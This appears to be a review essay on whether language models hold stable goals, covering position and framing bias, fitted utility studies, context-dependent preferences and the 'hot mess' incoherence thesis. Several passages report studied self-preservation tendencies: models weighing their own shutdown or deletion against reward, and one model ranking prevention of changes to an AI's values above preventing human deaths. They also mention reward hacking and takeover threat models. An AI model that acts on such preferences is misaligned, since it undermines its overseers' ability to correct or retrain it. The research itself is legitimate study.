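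Sometimes an agent has all the facts but cannot work out what follows from them. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, while 3% took the opposite pair. The popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair is strictly better, with the same chances of winning $250 or losing $750. When the researchers described the combined gambles to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one. Presumably both groups wanted more money, and the presentation changed only whether they could see how to get it.

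An agent may also choose correctly and then fail to carry out its intention. In the 2000 US presidential election, the ballot in Palm Beach County, Florida, listed candidates on two facing pages with a single column of punch holes between them. Many people who meant to vote for Al Gore apparently punched the hole for Pat Buchanan. Phi-3-mini may have made a mild version of this mistake in its answers about the radiator, where it gave substantial probability to "heat" but still answered "A".

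A layout can also carry real information, which a sensible agent should respond to. In many US states the major parties' candidates come first on the ballot, so a high position gives some information about a candidate. In one condition of an experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), popular options moved to the top of the list, so an agent that favored the top was partly following other agents' recommendations. A model trained on many ranked lists might expect the first item to be better even when an experimenter has shuffled the items. It might also take an exam-like layout as a sign that it is being tested. In these cases the format changes what the agent believes about the payoffs, so the second step fails.

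### When format changes the pull of the payoffs

So far the format has only pushed the choice one way or the other. It could also change how much the payoffs count. To allow for that, give each format $f$ its own bias $b_f$ and its own weight on payoffs $w_f$:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = w_f\,d + b_f$$

Suppose one layout has a weight of 1 and a bias of +1, and another has a weight of 0 and a bias of −1. At a payoff difference of $d=5$, the agent picks A with probability 0.998 under the first layout and 0.27 under the second. Doubling $d$ would not change the second probability, because the agent does not respond to the payoff under that layout.

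That would be real evidence against a stable goal. If the weight is clearly positive under some formats and zero under others, the best explanation is that the agent has the goal only in some contexts. If the weight is near zero under every format, the choices give no evidence that the agent has the goal at all. A negative weight under one format would be stranger still, because the agent would be working against a goal it pursues under other formats.

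Swapping the options at a single payoff level cannot distinguish these possibilities. A drop from 0.77 to 0.31 might come from a bias alone, a loss of weight, or both. The experimenter has to vary the payoff under each format, take many samples, and plot the log-odds against $d$. The slope of each line is the weight, and its height at $d = 0$ is the bias. Parallel lines suggest one goal plus a bias, while a flat line next to a steep one suggests that the format switches the goal's influence on and off. The third step of the argument, that behavior changes with the format, is therefore too coarse, because it does not separate a change in weight from a change in bias.

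Raising the temperature flattens every line, so raw slopes have to be compared at a fixed temperature. The ratio $b_f/w_f$ avoids this problem and measures how much extra payoff it takes to cancel the bias. A format that makes the payoffs hard to read will lower the weight even if the goal is intact, because an agent can't respond to a number it has misread. Before concluding that the goal is absent, an experimenter should check that the model can say, under the same format, which option has the higher payoff.

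### People as a comparison

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example concerns a disease that will kill 600 people unless someone acts. They told 152 students that one program would save 200 people for certain, and that another had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Of these students, 72% chose the first program. When 155 other students were given the same options in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first program, only 22% chose it.

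If each group is treated as a single chooser, these percentages correspond to a payoff difference of −0.16 and a bias of about ±1.1, which is close to the near-tie in the table above. The payoff difference is small because both programs save 200 people on average, so anyone who cares only about the expected number of survivors should be indifferent between them, even though hundreds of lives are at stake. Tversky and Kahneman instead argue that people avoid risks when they think in terms of gains and accept risks to avoid losses, so the description changes how good each option seems. Under both explanations, the students had a stable concern for human life.

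Changing the order of names on a ballot is much closer to a pure format change than describing survivors instead of deaths. The latter is a paraphrase, and perhaps an imperfect one, since "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) analyzed 473 candidates in California statewide elections between 1978 and 2002. Officials there draw the letters of the alphabet at random to set the order of the candidates, then rotate it through the state's 80 assembly districts.

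In general elections, being listed first gave Democratic and Republican candidates no detectable advantage (0.05 and −0.06 percentage points). In primaries, where all the candidates on a party's list belong to the same party, it gave them about two points. Candidates for the one nonpartisan office gained about two points in general elections and more than three in primaries. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, also found that candidates listed first had an advantage across more than 29,000 local elections in California.

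Some sources cite much larger figures. The Center for Civic Design (2025), in a guide to ballot randomization, repeats a finding that George W. Bush gained ten points in the 2000 presidential election from being listed first instead of last. Ho and Imai show that this was an artifact of the rotation, which happened to put Bush near the top in districts with more registered Republicans. Registration figures from before the election show almost the same pattern. Compared with all other positions, being listed first gained him about one point, which is within the range of chance.

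In Ho and Imai's explanation, a voter reads down the list and stops when learning about one more candidate no longer seems worth the effort. This predicts large effects where the ballot provides little information and where it lists many names, and their data supported both predictions. But they found no clear pattern by the prominence of the office, so their results do not quite show that order matters most where voters care least. In primaries the effect was sometimes larger for major offices, and Democratic candidates for the Senate gained more from first place in presidential years than in midterms. The guide from the Center for Civic Design cites an analysis of Ohio elections that found stronger effects in low-profile races, so the question remains open.

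Candidates in primaries also tend to agree on more than candidates in general elections, so a fully informed voter has less to gain from choosing one over another, and a less informed voter finds the difference harder to see. Ballots alone cannot show whether a voter was indifferent or uninformed. List length has a similar effect on models. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), their answers drifted towards the top of the list as the number of options grew, up to 160, even though the correct answers were spread evenly. Numbering the options in reverse did not remove the drift, so the cause was position rather than a preference for low numbers.

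Comparing a two-point effect in an election with a model that reverses its answer every time is misleading, because an election averages over many people with different preferences, and a layout changes the votes only of those who are nearly undecided. Sampling one model a thousand times is more like asking one undecided voter a thousand times. Suppose that voters' values of $d$ are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and that listing a name first raises each voter's log-odds of choosing it by one unit. The first name would get 55% of the vote, but a voter with $d=0$ would choose it 73% of the time, and always at a temperature near zero.

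On at least one task, people showed more position bias than most of the models did. In the herding experiment's control condition, both people and models chose from randomly ordered lists without seeing anyone else's choices, and most of the models showed little position bias.

Earlier work found less resemblance between models and people. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation on 2,578 pairs of survey questions. Some pairs differed in ways that shift people's answers, such as reversing the options or adding "don't know". Others differed only in typos and scrambled letters, which don't shift people's answers. No model matched the human pattern on all the changes, and every model's answers shifted significantly in response to at least some of the typos. Chat models trained on human feedback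 were less affected than their base models by the changes that sway people, but more affected by typos.

One result from Tjuatja and colleagues counts against the near-tie explanation. People who are sure of an opinion are harder to sway by rewording the question. In seven of the nine models, however, the study found no relation between how uncertain the model's original answers were and how far they moved, and in the other two the relation was weak. The test was imperfect because several of the changes altered the wording or the available answers, which can do more than tip a close decision. Still, near-ties explain at most part of the format sensitivity in models of that generation.

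### What it takes to attribute a goal

People's goals predict so much of their other behavior that nobody concludes from the disease problem that they have none. Daniel Dennett made this kind of predictive success the test for having beliefs and desires. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the "intentional stance", in which an observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The observer first assumes perfect rationality, then relaxes the assumption as needed. On this view, if the predictions are reliable and plentiful, the system really has those beliefs and desires.

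The predictions need not be perfect. An observer who assumes that a chess player wants to win usually can't name the next move, but can narrow dozens of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen. Attributing a goal to a model can likewise be justified if it helps predict what the model does when the payoffs differ greatly, even if it doesn't help when they are close. Dennett wrote in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to explain and predict it. By 1981 he stressed that although anyone is free to take the intentional stance, whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

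Dennett also allowed that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, the intentional stance no longer supports a stable interpretation, and there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. A model whose choice reverses with the layout could be like that on some questions. It would then be wrong to say that the model secretly prefers one option, but the reversal wouldn't show that it has no preferences about anything.

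Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, which is what the speaker produces on a given occasion, slips included. Someone who garbles a sentence when tired has not forgotten the grammar. Similarly, an agent with a stable goal could make erratic choices because something interferes between the goal and the action. There is some evidence of such a gap in models. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, a study of underspecified prompts, used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes could still identify the task when a poor prompt had led the model to the wrong output. This supports hidden competence at classifying text, but it does not show that the model has a goal, because a model can represent a task internally without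 having one.

A sceptic can reply that, with enough excuses, any behavior is compatible with any goal. If a model takes the worse option, its defender can say that it was indifferent, misread the prompt, or took the layout as a hint. Dennett notes that a lectern behaves exactly as a rational agent would if it believed it stood at the center of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. The lectern does not qualify as an agent, because someone made up these beliefs and desires to fit its behavior, so they predict nothing that was not already obvious. He also mentions astrologers' prophecies so vague that almost any event confirms them.

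The sceptic is right about after-the-fact excuses, so researchers should treat each one as a hypothesis that makes further predictions and could be proved wrong.

| Proposed explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference or a near-tie | A modest bonus for one option makes the agent choose it in both orders | The order still decides after a large bonus |
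| Ambiguity | Spelling out the intended reading removes the effect | The effect survives a prompt with only one reasonable reading |
| Misperception | Under the bad layout, the agent misreports the facts | It reports them correctly and still switches |
| Limited skill | More time, simpler steps or an easier way to answer reduces the effect | The effect is unchanged even when the task is trivial |
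| Format as information | The effect shrinks when the agent has good reason to believe the order is random | The agent acknowledges this and still follows the order |

The goal hypothesis must also rule out some behavior. If it is true, a trivial layout change should not outweigh a large payoff difference that the agent understands, and the agent should not become less likely to choose an option when that option's payoff rises and nothing else changes. Payoffs should also still affect its choices under any ordinary layout, unless the claim is only that the goal is context-bound. Anyone defending that weaker claim has to specify the contexts beforehand.

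These predictions should cover new cases. The LessWrong forum post *grokking the intentional stance* points out that an observer can require a goal-based account to hold in situations unlike those used to construct it. An account with a separate excuse for each past failure will usually do badly in new situations, because it gives no way to predict which excuse will apply next.

An explanation based on stable goals also has to predict choices better than rival explanations do. When a Qwen model chose between investments under a two-year deadline, the rule "choose the option listed first" predicts every choice. The goal of getting paid in time predicts only half of them, and the goal of getting the most money does no better. The only other explanation worth checking is that the model wanted to be paid in time but couldn't tell which investment would meet the deadline. Asking it which one would,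 with the investments listed in both orders, would be an easy test. With no deadline, however, a preference for the larger sum predicts 96% of the same model's choices, while the position rule predicts only about half.

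## Do the preferences measured in models survive a change of presentation?

The investment experiment measured a single preference. Other researchers measure hundreds at once by making a model choose between outcomes thousands of times, then looking for one scale of values that predicts its choices. Such a scale often predicts capable models' choices well. It changes more when researchers alter the available answers or the surrounding task than when they alter the layout. But researchers usually average over both option orders before fitting the scale, which can hide format brittleness.

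### From forced choices to utilities

*Utility Engineering* tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and usually sampled each prompt ten times. Testing all of the nearly 125,000 pairs would have cost too much, so a program selected which ones to test. It favored pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value or had come up in few comparisons.

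The researchers then computed fitted utilities, numbers whose differences predict the model's choices. Each outcome $x$ gets an average utility $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, as if its value to the model fluctuated from one choice to the next. The predicted probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{s}\right),\qquad s=\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}$$

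Here $\Phi$ stands for the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%.

Suppose a model chooses a horse over a kayak 69% of the time, and an apartment over the horse 84% of the time. For simplicity, let $s$ equal 1 for every pair. The horse's utility must then be 0.5 above the kayak's, and the apartment's must be 1 above the horse's. Only differences matter, so the kayak can have a utility of 0, the horse 0.5 and the apartment 1.5.

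These numbers predict that the model will choose the apartment over the kayak 93% of the time. If it does, one utility scale fits all three comparisons. If it usually chooses the kayak, its preferences form a cycle that no set of utilities can reproduce. Suppose the horse beats the kayak, the apartment beats the horse and the kayak beats the apartment, each 80% of the time. The best fit then gives all three the same utility and predicts an even split for every pair.

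### What a good fit shows

*Utility Engineering* reports that fitted utilities predict the choices of larger, more capable models more accurately. The chance of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models. Deciding each comparison by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible results are cycles. The large models were therefore not choosing at random or applying a new standard to each question.

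A good fit is weaker evidence about close decisions, because some of the choices are easy to predict. The list of outcomes includes both the kayak and an asteroid devastating the Earth, and almost any sensible scale predicts the choice between them. A good fit also does not show that a model would work to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

A model's measured preferences can change with the prompt's layout even when the same rule fits its choices well under each layout. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) fitted a two-parameter rule to models' choices between options that differed in average payoff and risk. For Qwen 3 14B, the rule explained 92% to 95% of the variation whether the prompt used the standard layout, a compact table or a neutral sentence, but one parameter was almost twice as large with the table as with the sentence. The paper also reports that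 position bias was concentrated where the two options had similar utilities, as the near-tie explanation predicts.

### Changes of layout

*Utility Engineering* tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with relabeled options, altered capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typos. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, across seven languages, and when the question followed long, unrelated software logs. This is good evidence that the broad ranking was stable in those two models. The tests don't show whether option order matters, because the researchers had already averaged over it.

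Answers to opinion surveys seem less stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They listed the possible answers in ascending or descending order, and asked for either an answer's number or its full text. These changes significantly shifted the answers of all five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, many of the shifts exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. The order of the possible answers could therefore make a model appear to share one country's values instead of another's.

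That comparison makes the models look more erratic than a comparison with individual people would. National averages hide most of the differences between people, so a person who moved one step along a four-point scale would also exceed 0.114. But the benchmark suits the claim Khan and colleagues were testing, that surveys can identify which culture a model resembles.

GPT-4o's utilities were stable but its survey answers were not, possibly because of differences between the two methods. In a survey, the model rates how strongly it agrees, and a slight bias can push it to a neighboring answer. In the utility study, it chose the better of two outcomes, and many of the pairs were far apart in value. The study also averaged over the order of the two options, which is similar to averaging over the direction of a survey's answer list.

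### Adding a neutral answer

One of the best-known results in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would apparently trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers obtained this exchange rate by fitting a curve to the utility of saving $N$ lives in each country:

$$U(N)=a\ln N+b$$

Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale that ran from preferring one country to preferring the other. GPT-4o chose the "no preference" midpoint in every comparison, but a hierarchy of countries appeared when they removed that option.

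A neutral option changes what the model can do, so this result is not format brittleness. Someone with a very slight preference might sensibly report no preference when allowed to, and still follow it when forced to choose. The result does affect what the exchange rate means, because the formula can turn a slight preference into a large ratio. If two countries share the same $a$, one life in the favored country is worth $e^{\Delta b/a}$ lives in the other, where $\Delta b$ is the gap between their values of $b$. With $a=0.2$ and a gap of 0.46, the exchange rate is ten to one. Yet in the simplified version of the choice formula above, a model with the same gap would choose one life in the favored country over one in the other only 68% of the time. Much of the large ratio comes from the small $a$, which means that the model barely responds to the number of lives.

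The neutral answers do not prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally, either. *Utility Engineering* notes that the model may deny favoring any nationality when asked directly, and training may have taught it to give that answer. A better test would offer a choice between saving ten lives in one country, saving one life in another, and a neutral option, because a model that values lives equally should choose to save the ten.

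Khan and colleagues also had models judge 600 pairs of cover letters, rewritten to express contrasting cultural values. Changing the number of points on the rating scale had an effect of at most 0.09 on ratings that ran from −1 to 1. Changing the model's role among hiring manager, job applicant and career coach had an effect of up to 0.37. The researchers consider the change of role trivial, but it is less purely a matter of format than the change of scale, because an employer and an applicant may reasonably want different things from a letter.

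### Changing the task around the question

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) focused on how the surrounding task affects a model's choices. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, a Qwen3 model, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model faced the same choices in five deployment contexts. In one it answered the bare question, and in the other four it reasoned about the question while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

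In the first experiment, models chose between countries on traits such as which has "cooler people" or is more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, 37% of the comparisons between contexts showed a significant difference. Paraphrasing produced a significant difference in 10% of tests, though this figure is rough because there were only 30 tests. Changing the temperature produced one in 5%, about the rate expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context (55%) and Llama 3.1 8B the least (25%), so stability did not increase with capability here.

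The second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and the model's own shutdown. The overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. However, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

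Exchange rates varied even more. Trhlik and colleagues calculated them by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of this instability comes from the arithmetic, because a ratio becomes very sensitive when its denominator is close to zero. But the value of a human life measured against a large sum of money, which should avoid most of that problem, still varied by a factor of about 1.9.

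None of this is format brittleness, because changing the deployment context changes the content of the request. A writer with stable values might choose one country for a lighthearted video and another for a news article because each suits its task. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects, but their results suggest that some preferences may depend on context. A safety test that uses only the bare question may therefore miss a preference that appears when the model is performing a task.

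The experiment also gives weak evidence of format brittleness. For the main comparison of countries, the researchers kept only decisions that stayed the same when they swapped the options, which excluded about a fifth of the trials. Random variation between samples may explain some of those disagreements. Still, the stable results under paraphrasing come from choices that had already stayed the same under one change of format.

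### Making one option better or worse

A model with real preferences should also like an option more when that option improves. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with 100 "ladders", each consisting of an outcome from *Utility Engineering* plus three worse and three better versions of it. For example, a ladder about an endangered species might run from extinction to full recovery. A model that prefers partial recovery to receiving a car should also prefer full recovery to the car. The researchers compared all seven versions of each outcome with the same 30 other outcomes, using ten samples in each option order.

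Their main measure is the share of sequences in which the model never becomes less likely to choose the ladder's outcome as that outcome improves. The average across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%, and a base model scored lowest, at 10.1%. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the mid-sized model was more coherent than the largest, so coherence did not improve steadily with scale as it had in *Utility Engineering*.

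When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. They were inconsistent when they weighed those versions against something else. The inconsistency was usually small, since how often they chose each version mostly rose through the sequence, with local dips. A model fails the whole sequence if it chooses one version in 10 of 20 samples and the next in 9.

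The measure also has the opposite flaw, because a model passes if its average stays the same across versions. A model that always answers "A" averages 50% on every version, so it gets a perfect score. This affects how to interpret the benefit of reasoning that Ajayi and colleagues found at every size of GPT-5.4.

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Reliable trend, reasoning off | Reliable trend, reasoning on |
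|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

The last two columns give the share of sequences in which choices showed a statistically reliable trend as the outcome improved. Reasoning made both reversals and these trends less common, so some of the gain may come from sequences that became flat. A flat sequence can be rational, since no version of a minor benefit should beat preventing a disaster. Reasoning also made the models' choices somewhat easier to predict from the version on offer, which suggests that part of the improvement is real. It did not help every model, though. GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

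A similar problem affects a result in *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), which classified 45.8% of 48 combinations of model and scenario as "unstable". Eight models played a game in which choosing 3 earned the most points. In most versions, choosing 3 also had a drawback for the model, such as shutdown, deletion or human oversight, which ranged from 0 to 10 in intensity. In another version, choosing 2 earned free time. The researchers sampled 50 answers at each intensity.

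"Unstable" here means that the choices did not move steadily in one direction as the intensity rose, or that they changed irregularly. It does not mean that answers changed with the format, since the layout stayed the same throughout. Sampling noise alone can cause this kind of instability. If the true rate of choosing 3 falls from 50% to 45% between two levels, 50 samples at each level will show a rise more than a quarter of the time. Of the 22 unstable combinations, 17 still showed a statistically significant response to intensity, and the other five all came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one of the 17, GPT-4o's rate of choosing 3 varied by the full 100 percentage points as the risk of deletion grew. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore provide evidence that many models respond unevenly to stakes, but almost no evidence about the effect of format.

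### Choosing a task and then doing it

All these choices were hypothetical, so the models could have answered carelessly. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models begin the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and answered it. In another, it picked one of two professional assignments and started work, which the researchers cut off without warning after 300 tokens. In a third, it chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task.

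The models had clear and often similar preferences. They preferred explaining concepts to recommending products, and scientific and technical work to real estate. They were also more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed a larger difference and were also more coherent, producing fewer cycles among the questions (a correlation of −0.67). That supports the main finding of *Utility Engineering* with newer models, different options and a choice that had at least some consequence.

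Wang and colleagues randomized the order of the options and estimated each model's position bias as a separate term, much like $b$ in the choice model from the previous section. Some biases were very large; on the professional assignments, Llama 3.3 70B's multiplied the odds of choosing the first option by 257. On average, models that reasoned before answering had less than half the bias of the other models on the questions, and about a quarter on the assignments.

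These biases affect the result about coherence, because the count of cycles used the raw choices. A model that always picks the first of two randomly ordered options is in effect choosing at random, so it produces many cycles. When the researchers excluded the most biased models, the correlation for questions weakened only slightly, to −0.60. For professional assignments it weakened to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 13 models. Wang and colleagues reply that cycles are incoherent whatever causes them, which is fair as a description of behavior. But for the assignments, the apparent growth in coherence may largely be a decline in position bias, which would not show that the underlying preferences became more orderly.

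### What averaging over formats can hide

Given enough samples, averaging over option orders recovers the right ranking if the bias simply adds to the preference. In the earlier choice model, the log-odds of choosing A are $d+b$ in one order and $d-b$ in the other, so the average of the two probabilities is above 50% whenever $d$ is positive, however large $b$ is.

Averaging over the two orders does not recover the strength of the preference, and with few samples it can miss the preference entirely. Let $d=2$, so an unbiased agent would choose A 88% of the time. With a bias of 5 toward the first option, the agent chooses A 99.9% of the time in one order and 5% in the other, for an average of 52%. In ten samples of each order, it will most likely pick the first option every time. The average is then exactly 50%, the same as for an agent with no preference.

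Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this pattern in recent models. They wrote 18 dilemmas in which no rule settled the answer, and collected 40 answers to each, swapping the options in half of them. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in both orders, which averages to perfect neutrality. To measure how far a model's choices depart from an even split, they used

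$$\text{extremity}=\text{average over dilemmas of } 2\,\lvert P-0.5\rvert$$

where $P$ is the share of answers that favor one side, averaged over both orders. The index is 0 for even splits and 1 for a model that always takes the same side.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06 and mostly gave the same letter in both option orders on all 18 dilemmas. With reasoning on, it mostly gave the same letter on only 22% of the dilemmas, and its score rose to 0.63. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share of such dilemmas fell from 61% in Anthropic's command-line client to 39% through the API, and then to 22% with reasoning on. A model that chose at random would reach about 34%. Reasoning was off in the first two conditions, so something else about the client must have made the model more brittle.

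*Utility Engineering* treats a repeated letter as a sign of indifference, and in some cases it probably is. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. This pattern suggests a real preference, with a near-tie around $3,000. But the dilemmas studied by Won and colleagues show that a model that repeats a letter can also make definite choices when it has room to reason. The reasoning may have created those choices instead of uncovering them, and Won and colleagues do not claim that it reveals a model's true values. In either case, the 50% average across the two orders was not evidence of balanced values.

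Researchers should therefore report the results for each order alongside the averages. They could also fit utilities separately under each format and compare the rankings. The average summarizes a real ranking if the rankings agree, but otherwise it describes a preference that the model may not have under any format.

Even a fixed format may not yield a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested seven open-weight models and found inconsistencies that persisted even when the prompt and option order stayed the same. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Assuming that a model switches between several consistent rankings often predicted its choices better than assuming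 a single one. Averaging over formats would blend these rankings. They need not represent competing values, however, since the method also found the equivalent of nearly five rankings when OLMo 3 7B judged which of two cities had more people, a question with only one correct ranking.

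## Does inconsistent failure mean that no goal is being pursued?

A model can fail in different ways when given the same prompt more than once. This may suggest that it was not pursuing a goal, since a stable goal ought to produce much the same failure each time. According to the "hot mess" thesis, which extends this reasoning to future AI, failures will look more like accidents than like plots. The research behind the thesis gives good evidence that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer, but much weaker evidence that inconsistent errors serve no goal, partly because its measure combines variation between prompts with variation between runs.

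### The conjecture

The thesis comes from a blog post in which the machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned a common picture of dangerous AI, where a superintelligent system pursues one wrong goal so single-mindedly that it takes over the world along the way. Such a system would have to be extremely coherent as well as extremely intelligent, but Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that coherence tends to fall as intelligence rises.

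Sohl-Dickstein based part of the case on language models, writing that when they behave oddly, it is almost never because they have a clear goal that competes with their instructions. Their behavior, on this account, is poorly conceived and depends on small details of the prompt's phrasing, the sampling technique and the random seed. This is an early version of the argument from brittleness, but only a change in phrasing is a change to the prompt. The sampling technique and the seed affect how the software draws tokens from the model's probabilities.

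Sohl-Dickstein then had colleagues rank 60 animals, people, organizations and machine learning models. Five people ranked them by intelligence and six by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each group (living creatures, organizations and models), those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot. He also notes that a clever plan may look incoherent to someone who does not understand it. A commenter on RobertM's 2026 LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* adds that the survey's definition of coherence favors simple goals. Under that definition, a thermostat ranks above Google because it regulates only one thing, whether or not Google undermines itself.

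Even if systems do become less coherent as they get smarter, they could still get better at achieving their goals. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. If capability grows tenfold while that fraction halves, the agent becomes five times as effective.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

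Hägele and colleagues, whose group includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the survey with measurements. They ran models many times on the same questions and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. A clock that always runs ten minutes slow has only bias, while one that is right on average but often several minutes fast or slow has only variance.

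For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version based on probabilities:

$$\text{Error}=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)}_{\text{Bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\right]}_{\text{Variance}}$$

Here $y$ puts all the probability on the correct answer, $f$ is the model's distribution over the options in one sample, and $\bar f$ is a kind of average of those distributions (their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one). $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Error-incoherence is then the share of the total error, across all questions $i$, that comes from variance:

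$$\text{Error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

The score is the share of a model's error that comes from scatter around its typical answer. It is 0 when the model makes the same error every time and 1 when all its error comes from scatter. Because the score is a share, a model that almost never fails can still score 1.

The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks were science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench), and questions about safety-relevant attitudes, such as whether the model would resist disconnection. The researchers took at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten prompts, each with a different set of worked examples, and took three samples per prompt, so the variance in those tests includes the effect of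 changing the prompt.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

On every task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could have caused the rise. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each question at the median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4.

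*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, offers a different explanation for the result of the median split. A long argument can plausibly reach more of the possible answers than a short one, which may support only one or two. The extra scatter would then come from the questions. The correlation would still be real, but we could infer less from it about how the same models fail at other things.

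In the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became more consistent as model size increased. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. RobertM objects that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they had a different target. The networks also chose each step without randomness, so the variance came from differences between starting points, and repeating a run from the same point would have produced none.

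### From inconsistent errors to industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post about the paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve. They therefore think research on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training measures success, becomes relatively more important.

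RobertM mainly objects that the inference relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent". The paper's measure would count a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 as extremely incoherent, although it would hardly ever go wrong, and a broken model that gave the same answer to every question as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's authors replied that the word had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post describes the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent.

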